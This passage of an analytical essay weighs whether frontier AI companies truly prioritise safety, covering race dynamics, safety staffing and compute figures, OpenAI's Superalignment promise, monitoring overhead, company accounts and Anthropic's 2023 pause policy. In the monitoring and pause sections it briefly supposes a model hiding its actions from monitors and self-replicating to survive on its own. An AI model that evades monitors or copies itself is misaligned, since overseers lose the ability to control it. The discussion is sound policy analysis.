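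If merging safety with research works, safety staff should catch more serious faults during training and still sometimes stop a launch. If they objected to fewer launches while more faults appeared after release, that would suggest they had lost power.

If companies have a direct interest in controlling their models, their security work should grow as the models become more capable, whether or not accidents are in the news. Anthropic's April effort fits this. But most of the reassigned teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer, and the July disclosures then showed that the effort had missed the environments where outside testers ran Anthropic's models. If companies repeatedly moved staff back to products while known gaps remained, their interest in control would look too weak to rely on.

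Amodei's admission about speed suggests another test: how rivals respond when Anthropic moves ahead. They can copy its safety practices, rush out their own models, or do both. If they mostly rush, Anthropic's lead is making the race more dangerous, however careful the company itself is.

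## The case that sincere priority is not enough

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to a colleague's public resignation by agreeing that AI could kill everyone. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field) and that the company wasn't clearly on track to solve it. He personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

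Hubinger describes a company that means what it says about safety and may fail anyway. People who take this view can accept every figure the companies give about their safety teams, because they are asking whether the work is adequate. They would welcome Anthropic doubling its alignment staff, but would still ask whether the larger team could solve the problem in time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be the best of the available options and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". This view also doesn't depend on the critics being right about commercial pressure. Safety work could lose priority at a company and still be adequate if the danger is small.

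Hubinger was writing about systems that don't exist yet, and researchers often start work on a problem without knowing how they will solve it. His admission is more worrying because Anthropic is also helping to develop those systems.

### How good intentions could speed up the race

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) tries to explain why well-meaning people would do this. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter in late November. He praises the company's alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent unilateral sacrifices, and he is confident that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he left partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

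He thinks Anthropic was founded on the belief that the people building the most powerful AI should understand its risks. He argues that if Anthropic's staff think they will do more good than their rivals, they will see keeping the company ahead as a way of doing good, and a safety measure that might make it lose its lead will look dangerous in itself. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for deciding to take such measures.

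Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying on an old podcast, "I think we shouldn't be racing ahead", which fits the middle stage. Zarkesh also thinks competitive pressure explains why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and retreated on storing customers' prompts.

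Money matters less in this account than in the critics' case. Alder and Birch would both have been careful if releasing first had earned them nothing extra, but people who race because they distrust their rival would keep racing even then. The model by Armstrong and colleagues represents this distrust as enmity, *e*, and lowering *e* alone makes each team more careful. With two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, and *µ* still set to 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% when *e* is 1 to 33% when *e* is 0.75, and to zero when *e* is 0.5.

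Zarkesh's most original claim is that Anthropic has a reason to keep distrusting its rivals. The company justifies advancing AI capabilities largely by saying it can't trust others to lead. If it came to trust OpenAI more, its own speed would be harder to defend, and its staff would have to consider whether work they were proud of had done harm. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation Hubinger was answering, said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he too described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

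Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Companies guard these numbers because they show how fast their models are improving. Rivals that want to slow down together need some shared measure of speed, so Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch". He concedes that OpenAI may prefer this measure because it would suit the company, and that pretraining loss is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do. But every measure will favour somebody, and he worries that Anthropic will always find a reasonable objection to one that would make it lose its lead. He also complains that Amodei gave the disclosure a single sentence in his November essay. He writes that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you hoped to influence, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*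 (2026).

Some of Anthropic's distrust of its rivals is probably deserved. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's suspicion has a history. The gap between Anthropic and its rivals may have narrowed since. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to slow AI development deliberately. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the letter as a sign that rival labs increasingly share Anthropic's main worry. But the employees' worry doesn't guarantee that their chief executives would hold back a model.

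Zarkesh's claims about Anthropic's effect on rivals are harder to check. He says Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and helping China through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. All of this is plausible, but working out how much faster the race became would require knowing what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic.

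### Staying ahead as a safety plan

One reply to Zarkesh is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to a less careful one. Alexander (2026) develops this into a plan in *Against SURA*. SURA is his name for the view that companies must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whatever their rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but in case nobody can arrange one, he proposes that the companies that take alignment seriously build up a lead over those that don't. Just before AI becomes superintelligent, they would stop together and use the whole lead for alignment research, with help from their very advanced models. They would release the result at the last moment before the others catch up. Alexander calls this dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything better if nobody can stop the race.

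Whether a careful company should stay in the race depends partly on how much it speeds up the others. Suppose Alder is ahead of Birch and more careful. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if Alder builds superintelligence first and 30% if Birch does so at the same pace. If Birch kept that pace after Alder quit, quitting would raise the risk by ten points, so Alder should stay. But Birch might slow down without a leader to catch, and if the extra time cut its risk to below 20%, Alder would do more good by quitting.

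Now suppose Alder's staff have been too suspicious, and Birch's real risk is 22%. The extra time would then need to cut that risk by only about a tenth to make quitting the better choice. The bias that Zarkesh describes therefore matters, because if Alder's staff overestimate how careless Birch is, or underestimate how much they are speeding Birch up, they will stay when they should quit.

Birch's staff may be making the same calculation with the company names swapped. Both companies would then race for the sake of safety, and at least one would be wrong about which is safer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a similar objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He recalls that Alexander himself praised logical debate as a weapon that works better for people who are right. Buterin thinks racing ahead lacks this virtue, and that Alexander's plan is functionally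 the same as the openly domineering version, in which "we are the good guys" and so must get there first.

That shows why a company's confidence in itself is a poor reason to let it lead, though one company may still be more careful than another. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways and that the company has probably improved some of its rivals' practices.

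CA23's more practical objection is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month to use for a pause, while Alexander's examples are leads of two and six months. The company would also have to stop when its model was most valuable and its rivals were close behind. Anthropic's November delay is some evidence that it can hold back, but that was a much easier test because the company kept doing research in the meantime.

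Amodei's statements leave room for an option between leading and quitting. In October he wrote, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, that the forces behind the Race to the Top are "hugely more effective" when a company is at the frontier. In November he conceded that they also work for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic may therefore only need to stay close to the front, which is roughly the strategy Zarkesh says it abandoned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses the same concession to argue that Anthropic should stop pulling rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, because he considers the safety standards this is meant to promote "woefully inadequate".

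### When one country slows down

Rivals in other countries make the problem harder. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" to argue that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed itself down. In his November essay, he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also said that careful choices could make the risks "very small".

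The AI Futures Project thinks this can't work without China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so if the United States slowed down alone, it would lose its lead before finishing the safety work. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

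The group's modelling suggests how little time the steps now under discussion would buy.

| Step | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic delays one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Developers wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated; about 4 weeks before nearly all white-collar work is |
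| Developers wait 60–90 days | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect than delaying a single run because it slows every round in which one model helps to build the next. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. The figures for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, but five months is still a small part of "many years".

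Lifland and Amodei disagree less than this suggests. Amodei also wants the United States to pursue coordination with China, while keeping its export controls. Because Amodei seldom mentions international coordination, Lifland infers that he thinks a domestic slowdown would be enough. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would want the United States to resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. So even the AI Futures Project accepts part of the case for staying ahead, but only after a serious attempt at a deal has failed.

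What companies do to bring about such a deal is therefore an important test. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely, but he is sure that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei's November proposals go some way towards this. They would let the government block a company's internal training as well as its releases, and would impose the 60-to-90-day wait on Anthropic along with everyone else. This counts against Zarkesh's fear that the company can't support a rule that might make it lose its position, though a rule that hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI would be a harder test.

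### How much would be enough?

The companies can fairly object that nobody can say how much safety work is enough until people agree on how large the danger is. Suppose a society will accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If the chance without any safety work is 10%, that work has to remove 99% of the risk. If the chance is 0.2%, it has to remove only half. A safety budget that is ample in the second case could fall far short in the first.

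Expert opinion doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something as severe (Fortune, 2026). When the question specified humanity losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The difference probably reflects the wording of the questions more than the danger.

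Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic looks very good if the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are well beyond what those methods can solve. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he gives no measure of when that condition would be met. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique of the company's theory of change, also finds no clear account of how Anthropic would decide to halt.

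People can judge some safety efforts inadequate without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. A company with no plan for controlling superintelligence can't show that the risk of building it is below one in 1,000, or even one in ten. Someone who expects alignment to be easy might not mind, but most people would want to see a plan before the company went ahead.

A rule can also avoid the need to measure each model's danger. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, so somebody would have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks such decisions are bound to be disputed while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could enforce a cap without agreeing on how dangerous any particular model is, though whoever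 set the cap would still have to judge how much delay was worthwhile.

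## How much staff, money and computing power go to safety

In March 2026, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (3.4%) worked full-time on safety. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published this count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) and called it a "rough estimate".

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a digest entry about the column, puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If Olson used those figures in her total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. The average of 3.4% is therefore a poor guide to any one company and overstates xAI's share. Mentat also says the counting method is undisclosed and a "safety" role is undefined. Alignment researchers, policy staff and people who attack a model to find its weaknesses do different jobs, and a count can include or leave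 out any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Future of Life Institute no headcounts for their safety teams.

### What the 3.4% depends on

Olson divided by all 11,000 employees, including those who sell subscriptions or run the payroll. If half of them were technical staff, dividing by technical staff alone would double the share. If Olson also left out 300 people who protect model weights or look for misuse, including them would add about 5.5 percentage points more. Both the one-half and the 300 are invented to illustrate how much the result depends on who is counted.

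| Who counts as safety staff | Share of 11,000 employees | Share of 5,500 technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Olson's 373 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Olson's 373 and the 300 others | 6.1% | 12.2% |

A critic could quote the lowest of these figures and a press office the highest, and both would be describing the same workforce.

Counting only full-time safety staff also misses people who do safety work as part of another job. Anthropic asked the people who had built flawed training environments to help repair them, and most of those people presumably don't have "safety" in their job titles. If 1,000 researchers each spent a tenth of their time on such repairs, they would do as much work as 100 full-time safety staff, but none of them would be counted.

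Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an earlier estimate of the whole field, estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. He built the total up organisation by organisation, and readers objected that his figures for the AI companies were too low. Olson's count gives that objection some support. If all 373 people she counted did technical work, fewer than 230 of McAleese's 600 would be left for every university, nonprofit, government institute and other company in the world, which seems too few. Part of the gap could be due to growth in the months between the two counts, and Olson may have included jobs that McAleese would have called non-technical. Both sets of company figures are probably too uncertain to treat as exact.

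### More people, smaller share

According to Mentat, news came out three days after Olson's column appeared that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce within the year. OpenAI would have to nearly double its safety staff too to keep their share of the workforce the same, so that share could fall even if it hired many safety researchers.

Suppose a company starts with 100 safety staff among 1,000 employees, and a few years later has 250 among 5,000.

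| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Safety staff | 100 | 250 |
| Safety's share | 10% | 5% |
| Other employees per member of safety staff | 9 | 19 |

The company's safety staff has grown by 150%, but its share of all employees has halved, from 10% to 5%. Only 150 of the 4,000 new employees work on safety. The company would have needed 400 to keep the share at 10%.

How much the smaller share matters depends on what the safety staff do. Hiring more salespeople doesn't make it harder for a researcher to study how to detect lying in a model, so for that kind of work the number of safety staff is a better measure than their share. But a reviewer who checks each product before launch has more to do when other teams build more products. If the 4,000 new employees mostly build and launch products, 250 reviewers could be more rushed than 100 were.

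A falling share also needn't mean that managers have lost interest in safety. On McAleese's figures, the number of technical safety researchers in the world doubled in three years, while OpenAI planned to almost double its staff in one. A company growing that fast would struggle to keep its safety share by hiring experienced people, because there are too few of them and its rivals want them too. It could still train newcomers or move its own engineers to safety work. A shortage of specialists can therefore explain a falling share for a year or two, but after that it is a poor excuse for a company that could have moved some of its thousands of capable engineers.

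### Anthropic moves 100 people

In November 2026 Anthropic planned to reassign "more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team", according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Rojas, reporting the same decision, wrote that the engineers would move to safety projects, which may not mean a single team.

Mentat estimates that Anthropic had about 5,000 employees in mid-2026, so 100 people are about 2% of the company. The transfer could still greatly increase its safety staff. Olson's count leaves about 170 full-time safety staff for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined in March. If half of them worked at Anthropic, the transfer would more than double its safety staff of about 85. Anthropic probably had more than 85 before the transfer, because the count was rough and the company kept growing after March. Even if it had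 300, the transfer would add a third.

Moving researchers from capability work to safety is better evidence that a company puts safety ahead of capabilities than hiring the same number of safety researchers, because moving them takes staff away from capability research. Suppose a company has 1,000 capability researchers and 150 safety researchers. If it hires 100 more safety researchers, it has four capability researchers for each safety researcher and develops new models as fast as before. If it moves 100 capability researchers to safety instead, the ratio falls to 3.6 to one, and capability research loses a tenth of its staff.

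The transfer is a smaller sacrifice than it looks, though, because Anthropic announced it together with the delay to its next pretraining run, so some of the people who would have worked on that run had less to do in the meantime. The sacrifice becomes larger if they are still working on safety once pretraining begins. It's too early to assume they will be, since most of the teams Anthropic reassigned in April had met the conditions for going back by early summer. Amodei called the company's voluntary measures in November "first steps" that it hopes to formalize over time. One way to do that would be to set a minimum number of safety staff.

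Some of the new work will also be hard to classify as safety or ordinary business. Deutscher reported that Anthropic is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own code, as part of a wider effort to make its model weights harder to steal. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to do some of this even if its models were harmless.

### Counting what the companies publish

The companies don't publish staff numbers by team, so Lennart Finke looked at their published research. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), he collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023.

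He asked a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the probability of safety to yes or no, so a title with a 51% chance of being about safety counted as much as one with a 99% chance. A title with a 45% chance did not count as safety, even if safety was the most likely of the three subjects. He then fitted a curve to each company's yes-or-no results to estimate how the safety share of its publications had changed over time.

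The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's "very robust downwards trend" the biggest surprise in the data. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety comes largely from what it did around 2023, and that people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only on their current output might rank them equally.

There are too few posts to support that conclusion. Anthropic published about 17 of them a year. If 40% of those were about safety, a 90% confidence interval for the underlying share would run from roughly 20% to 60%. OpenAI averaged only about six posts a year, so one extra safety post would change its share in a typical year by some 17 percentage points. Finke's curve also uses data from neighbouring years, so his intervals should be narrower than these, but he noted in a later version of the study that they still overlap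 or almost overlap. The evidence for differences between companies is therefore weaker than the evidence for a trend within any one of them.

Anthropic's downward trend may not reflect a drop in its safety research. A reader of that version pointed out that Finke's program hadn't searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place where many of its safety posts appear. Finke agreed that he would have to add it. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing there over time, its main blog would show a decline even if the company was publishing more safety research overall. Finke also suggested that the decline could have appeared because the teams behind products such as Claude Code had become more vocal while safety research stayed the same.

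The rise at OpenAI could be misleading for the opposite reason. Companies guard their capability research because rivals could use it, and another of Finke's readers argued that public data can't answer the question because frontier companies rarely share this work. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects every year, and publishes all of the safety work. In the first year it also publishes 30 of the capability projects, so safety makes up 40% of its output. Two years later it has become more secretive and publishes only 10. Safety is now 67% of its published output, though nobody at the company has changed what they work on. Growing competition would have this effect, so a rising safety share in a company's publications could be a symptom of the commercial pressure that critics worry about.

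Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share of its papers for a reason unrelated to safety. Finke added that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seemed to report that it was harder for them to get resources or permission to publish. This evidence is second-hand and he gives no numbers, but people inside a company know things about their own budgets that a count of its papers can't show.

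He called the study's measurement accurate but doubted that it had much connection to what he wanted to know. His doubt was fair, but "accurate" is generous for Anthropic, given the missed blog. The study is still a useful warning against judging either company by its reputation.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Headcount is a worse measure of how much research a team can do than it used to be, because AI models now do part of the work and experiments on large models need many chips. A safety team of 50 people with plenty of compute may get more done than a team of 100 that has to wait for it.

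OpenAI made the best-known promise about compute in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence. The 20% was a share of a fixed amount, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promise was much smaller than a fifth of OpenAI's compute, as people have often shortened it. The company didn't say how large that fixed amount was or how it would spread the 20% over the four years.

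Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by that date. The promise would then cover 20 units, or five a year over four years. If the company used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, the team's five units would be 10% of the total in the first year, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and 1.25% in the fourth. OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still have given the team less than 3% of the compute it used over the four years.

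By most accounts the team received much less than it was promised. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that month that it had at times been "struggling for compute". In a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips.

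OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the 1–2% from Farrow and Marantz's sources was a share of all the company's compute. This difference could explain only a small part of the gap, because OpenAI closed the team within a year of announcing it, when the team's share in the example would still have been around 10%. OpenAI could also have meant to give the team most of the promised compute in later years. That would have been defensible, since alignment researchers can learn more from stronger models, but it doesn't fit well with turning down the team's requests and then disbanding it.

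The sources are former insiders, mostly anonymous, and some had left unhappy. But several people gave similar accounts to different reporters two years apart, and Leike gave his under his own name. This is probably the clearest documented case of a frontier company promising a specific amount of a scarce resource to safety and not delivering it. It involves one team at one company, and it ended in 2024.

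### The 20% that monitoring adds

In August 2026, during its pause in training, OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute needed for whatever it covers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Because this is extra compute for work OpenAI is doing anyway, it does not show that OpenAI has kept its earlier promise, which was for 20% of a fixed stock of compute.

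How much of OpenAI's total compute goes to monitoring depends on how much of its activity the system covers. If the covered work made up a fraction *c* of the company's compute before monitoring began, then monitoring's share of the new total is

0.2*c* / (1 + 0.2*c*)

| Work covered (*c*) | Monitoring's share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

If OpenAI monitored everything it ran, monitoring would use a sixth of its compute. OpenAI monitors only its riskiest work, so the actual share is lower, though it should grow if more of its work becomes risky.

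The two kinds of compute also serve different purposes. The Superalignment team was supposed to find out how to align systems much more capable than people, which could take years and might fail. Monitors track what current models are doing so that someone can stop them. OpenAI needs both the research and the monitoring, and doing one well doesn't make up for neglecting the other. If a future model learned to hide its actions from monitors, the company would need the kind of research that the Superalignment team was set up to do.

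Monitoring may well use more compute than alignment research. In the example above, OpenAI used 400 units of compute in the fourth year of the promise, of which five were meant for the Superalignment team. Monitors would use eight units if OpenAI monitored a tenth of that work, and 40 if it monitored half. A critic could therefore be right that OpenAI never provided the compute it promised for alignment research, even if a spokesperson is also right that it now uses more compute for safety than ever.

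Constantin also reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring, so the cost comes out of its own margins. The spending doesn't raise its models' scores on any benchmark. But OpenAI has a financial interest in the monitoring, which it introduced after the Hugging Face breach, because another breach like that would be expensive for the company too.

The percentage is a poor guide to how well the monitoring works. If OpenAI's engineers found a way to do the same checks with half the compute, the overhead would fall to 10% without making anyone less safe, even though OpenAI would look less committed to safety. The 20% also leaves out other safety work that uses compute, such as the smaller training jobs and evaluations OpenAI ran to test its safeguards while its largest training run was on hold.

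### What company accounts show

Anthropic's stock market listing required it to publish audited accounts. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, states the company's commitment to AI "safety and responsibility" on the cover. The prospectus also names a public purpose that the company must balance against its shareholders' financial interests. The accounts are a natural place to look for how much Anthropic spends on its commitment to safety and responsibility.

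The accounts do show how much Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure. It spent $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra's 2026 profile of the company. The nine-month total was $18.8 billion, compared with $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. This expense covers more than serving customers, so it presumably includes training runs and safety experiments. Neither EconoTimes nor Sacra gives a figure for safety. Companies usually sort their costs into categories such as research and sales, and safety work is spread over several of them.

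Without that figure, the growth in spending doesn't show whether safety has gained or lost priority. If safety work had used 10% of Anthropic's compute budget in the first nine months of 2025 and 4% in 2026, spending on it would have risen 72%, from $438 million to $752 million. Only 2.3% of the 2026 budget would have been needed to keep the amount level. When a company's compute budget more than quadruples in a year, almost any safety programme will grow in dollars unless the company actively cuts it. A frontier company's claim in 2026 that it spends more on safety than last year is therefore very weak, and a critic would learn much more from safety's share of the budget.

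Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's reckoning from the prospectus. If a safety researcher costs $2 million a year in pay and overheads, which may not be a generous estimate for this job, another 1,000 would cost $2 billion a year, or about 1.5% of the cash on hand. Anthropic could afford that, so if its safety teams are too small, lack of money isn't the reason. A shortage of good candidates, or a decision to use them for something else, is a more plausible explanation.

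Compute is scarcer. Sacra reports that Anthropic's margins shrank in the third quarter mainly because it bought $5 billion of higher-cost compute on short-term contracts, a sign that it was short of chips. A safety team that asks for more chips is then competing with paying customers and with the training of the next model. Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, of which nearly $70 billion falls due within 12 months of September. These should eventually ease the shortage, but Anthropic has to earn enough to pay for them, which will give its managers a strong reason to use the new chips commercially.

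Some of the cost of safety is lost revenue, which companies don't record as spending. Sacra cites Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of $33.2 billion. Many of these customers may have done nothing dangerous, since the estimate includes those who broke only the commercial terms. But if Anthropic enforced its rules perfectly and lost all of them, its accounts would show lower sales, which an investor might mistake for weak demand. A company that refused dangerous business could therefore look less successful than its rivals without looking any safer.

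Anthropic's prospectus was written for investors, and Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because Anthropic wants to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, the prospectus is a better guide to what Anthropic thought investors wanted to hear than to how it would behave. Anthropic announced the pretraining delay and the transfer of staff about five weeks after filing the prospectus.

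The other large companies' accounts don't help either. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reports the cost of developing its general AI models together with other corporate expenses. In 2021 Meta, then called Facebook, said it had spent more than $13 billion on "safety and security" since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. That is more than 100 times as many people as Olson found at four AI companies five years later, because Facebook was counting the people who review posts on its social networks.

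## How written promises and public statements have changed

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month OpenAI's Sam Altman also told a Senate committee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. In September Anthropic promised in writing to stop training its models if its safeguards fell behind. The belief that these companies once put safety first rests largely on what their leaders said and promised that year.

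### What the leaders have said since

By early 2025 the same people were talking much more about who would lead in AI. In January, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Dario Amodei argued for tighter controls on chip exports so that the United States and its allies would stay ahead. In February Demis Hassabis and a Google colleague, James Manyika, wrote about a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead. In May Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful models.

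Altman reversed himself most clearly, since he had proposed licensing two years earlier. Amodei's position is easier to reconcile with the 2023 statement, because someone can believe both that AI might kill everyone and that this is more likely if an authoritarian state builds it first. That winter he also complained that an international AI summit in Paris had paid too little attention to the risks. The leaders' talk of competition shows what they chose to ask for once DeepSeek had narrowed the gap and a government less inclined to regulate had taken office in Washington, but it doesn't show that they had stopped believing in the danger.

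In 2026, AI companies began to talk about slowing down. After Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos that they would prefer a pause if everyone paused, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or stop frontier development. The Future of Life Institute points out that they heavily qualified this support, since well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would all have to stop at once on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and nobody said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

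Amodei's September essay went a little further, proposing that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but it cannot take the other two steps alone. Amodei's second essay added an outline for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

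He also wrote there that pausing was undesirable, which seems to conflict with what he had said at Davos in January. He may have meant that a pause would be good if everybody joined but that nobody could arrange one, though that would make it infeasible rather than undesirable. In autumn 2026 the leaders called for slower development, but they still hadn't asked governments to stop it.

### What talk can prove

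Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI the same month. He may have meant what he signed and decided that he had better compete if others wouldn't stop, but his signature was a very poor predictor of what he would do.

A statement is weaker evidence of sincerity when insincere people are more likely to make it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chief executive would really slow development even if it hurt the company. Suppose also that a sincere executive is 90% likely to call publicly for slower development, while an insincere one is 60% likely to do so because it pleases worried staff and politicians. Hearing the call should then raise the estimated chance that the executive is sincere from 50% to only 60%. If an insincere executive were only 10% likely to make the call, the estimate should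 rise to 90%.

In 2026, chief executives of AI companies probably had little reason to fear that calling for restraint would frighten investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its November delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and the delay may still prove expensive. The institute's reviewers also found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match how their companies did business or what they said about new laws.

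A statement is better evidence of someone's real position when it embarrasses them. Altman gained little with safety-minded staff by opposing licensing in his 2025 testimony, so it is probably better evidence of his real policy than his 2023 testimony. For the same reason, a company's admission that it won't stop developing AI unless others do is easier to believe than a promise to stop alone.

Written promises have an advantage over speeches because they can specify in advance what would count as breaking them. Outsiders can then at least see when a company changes the terms.

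### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It classed its best model at the time, Claude 2, as ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but wasn't yet useful for causing a catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

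The promise worked as follows:

1. Anthropic would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold, and at least every three months.
2. If a test suggested that the model was nearing the next level, Anthropic would check whether the safeguards for that level were ready.
3. If they weren't, it would pause training and study the risk.
4. If the risk was real, it wouldn't resume until it had defined the next level and put the required security in place.

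Anthropic aimed to set its tests to trigger a warning before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in computing power. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning, its computing power could increase fourfold before the next test and still leave a 1.5-fold margin.

The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed for loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe, but otherwise rejected the excuse that rivals were doing worse. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a paper for the British government that autumn, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

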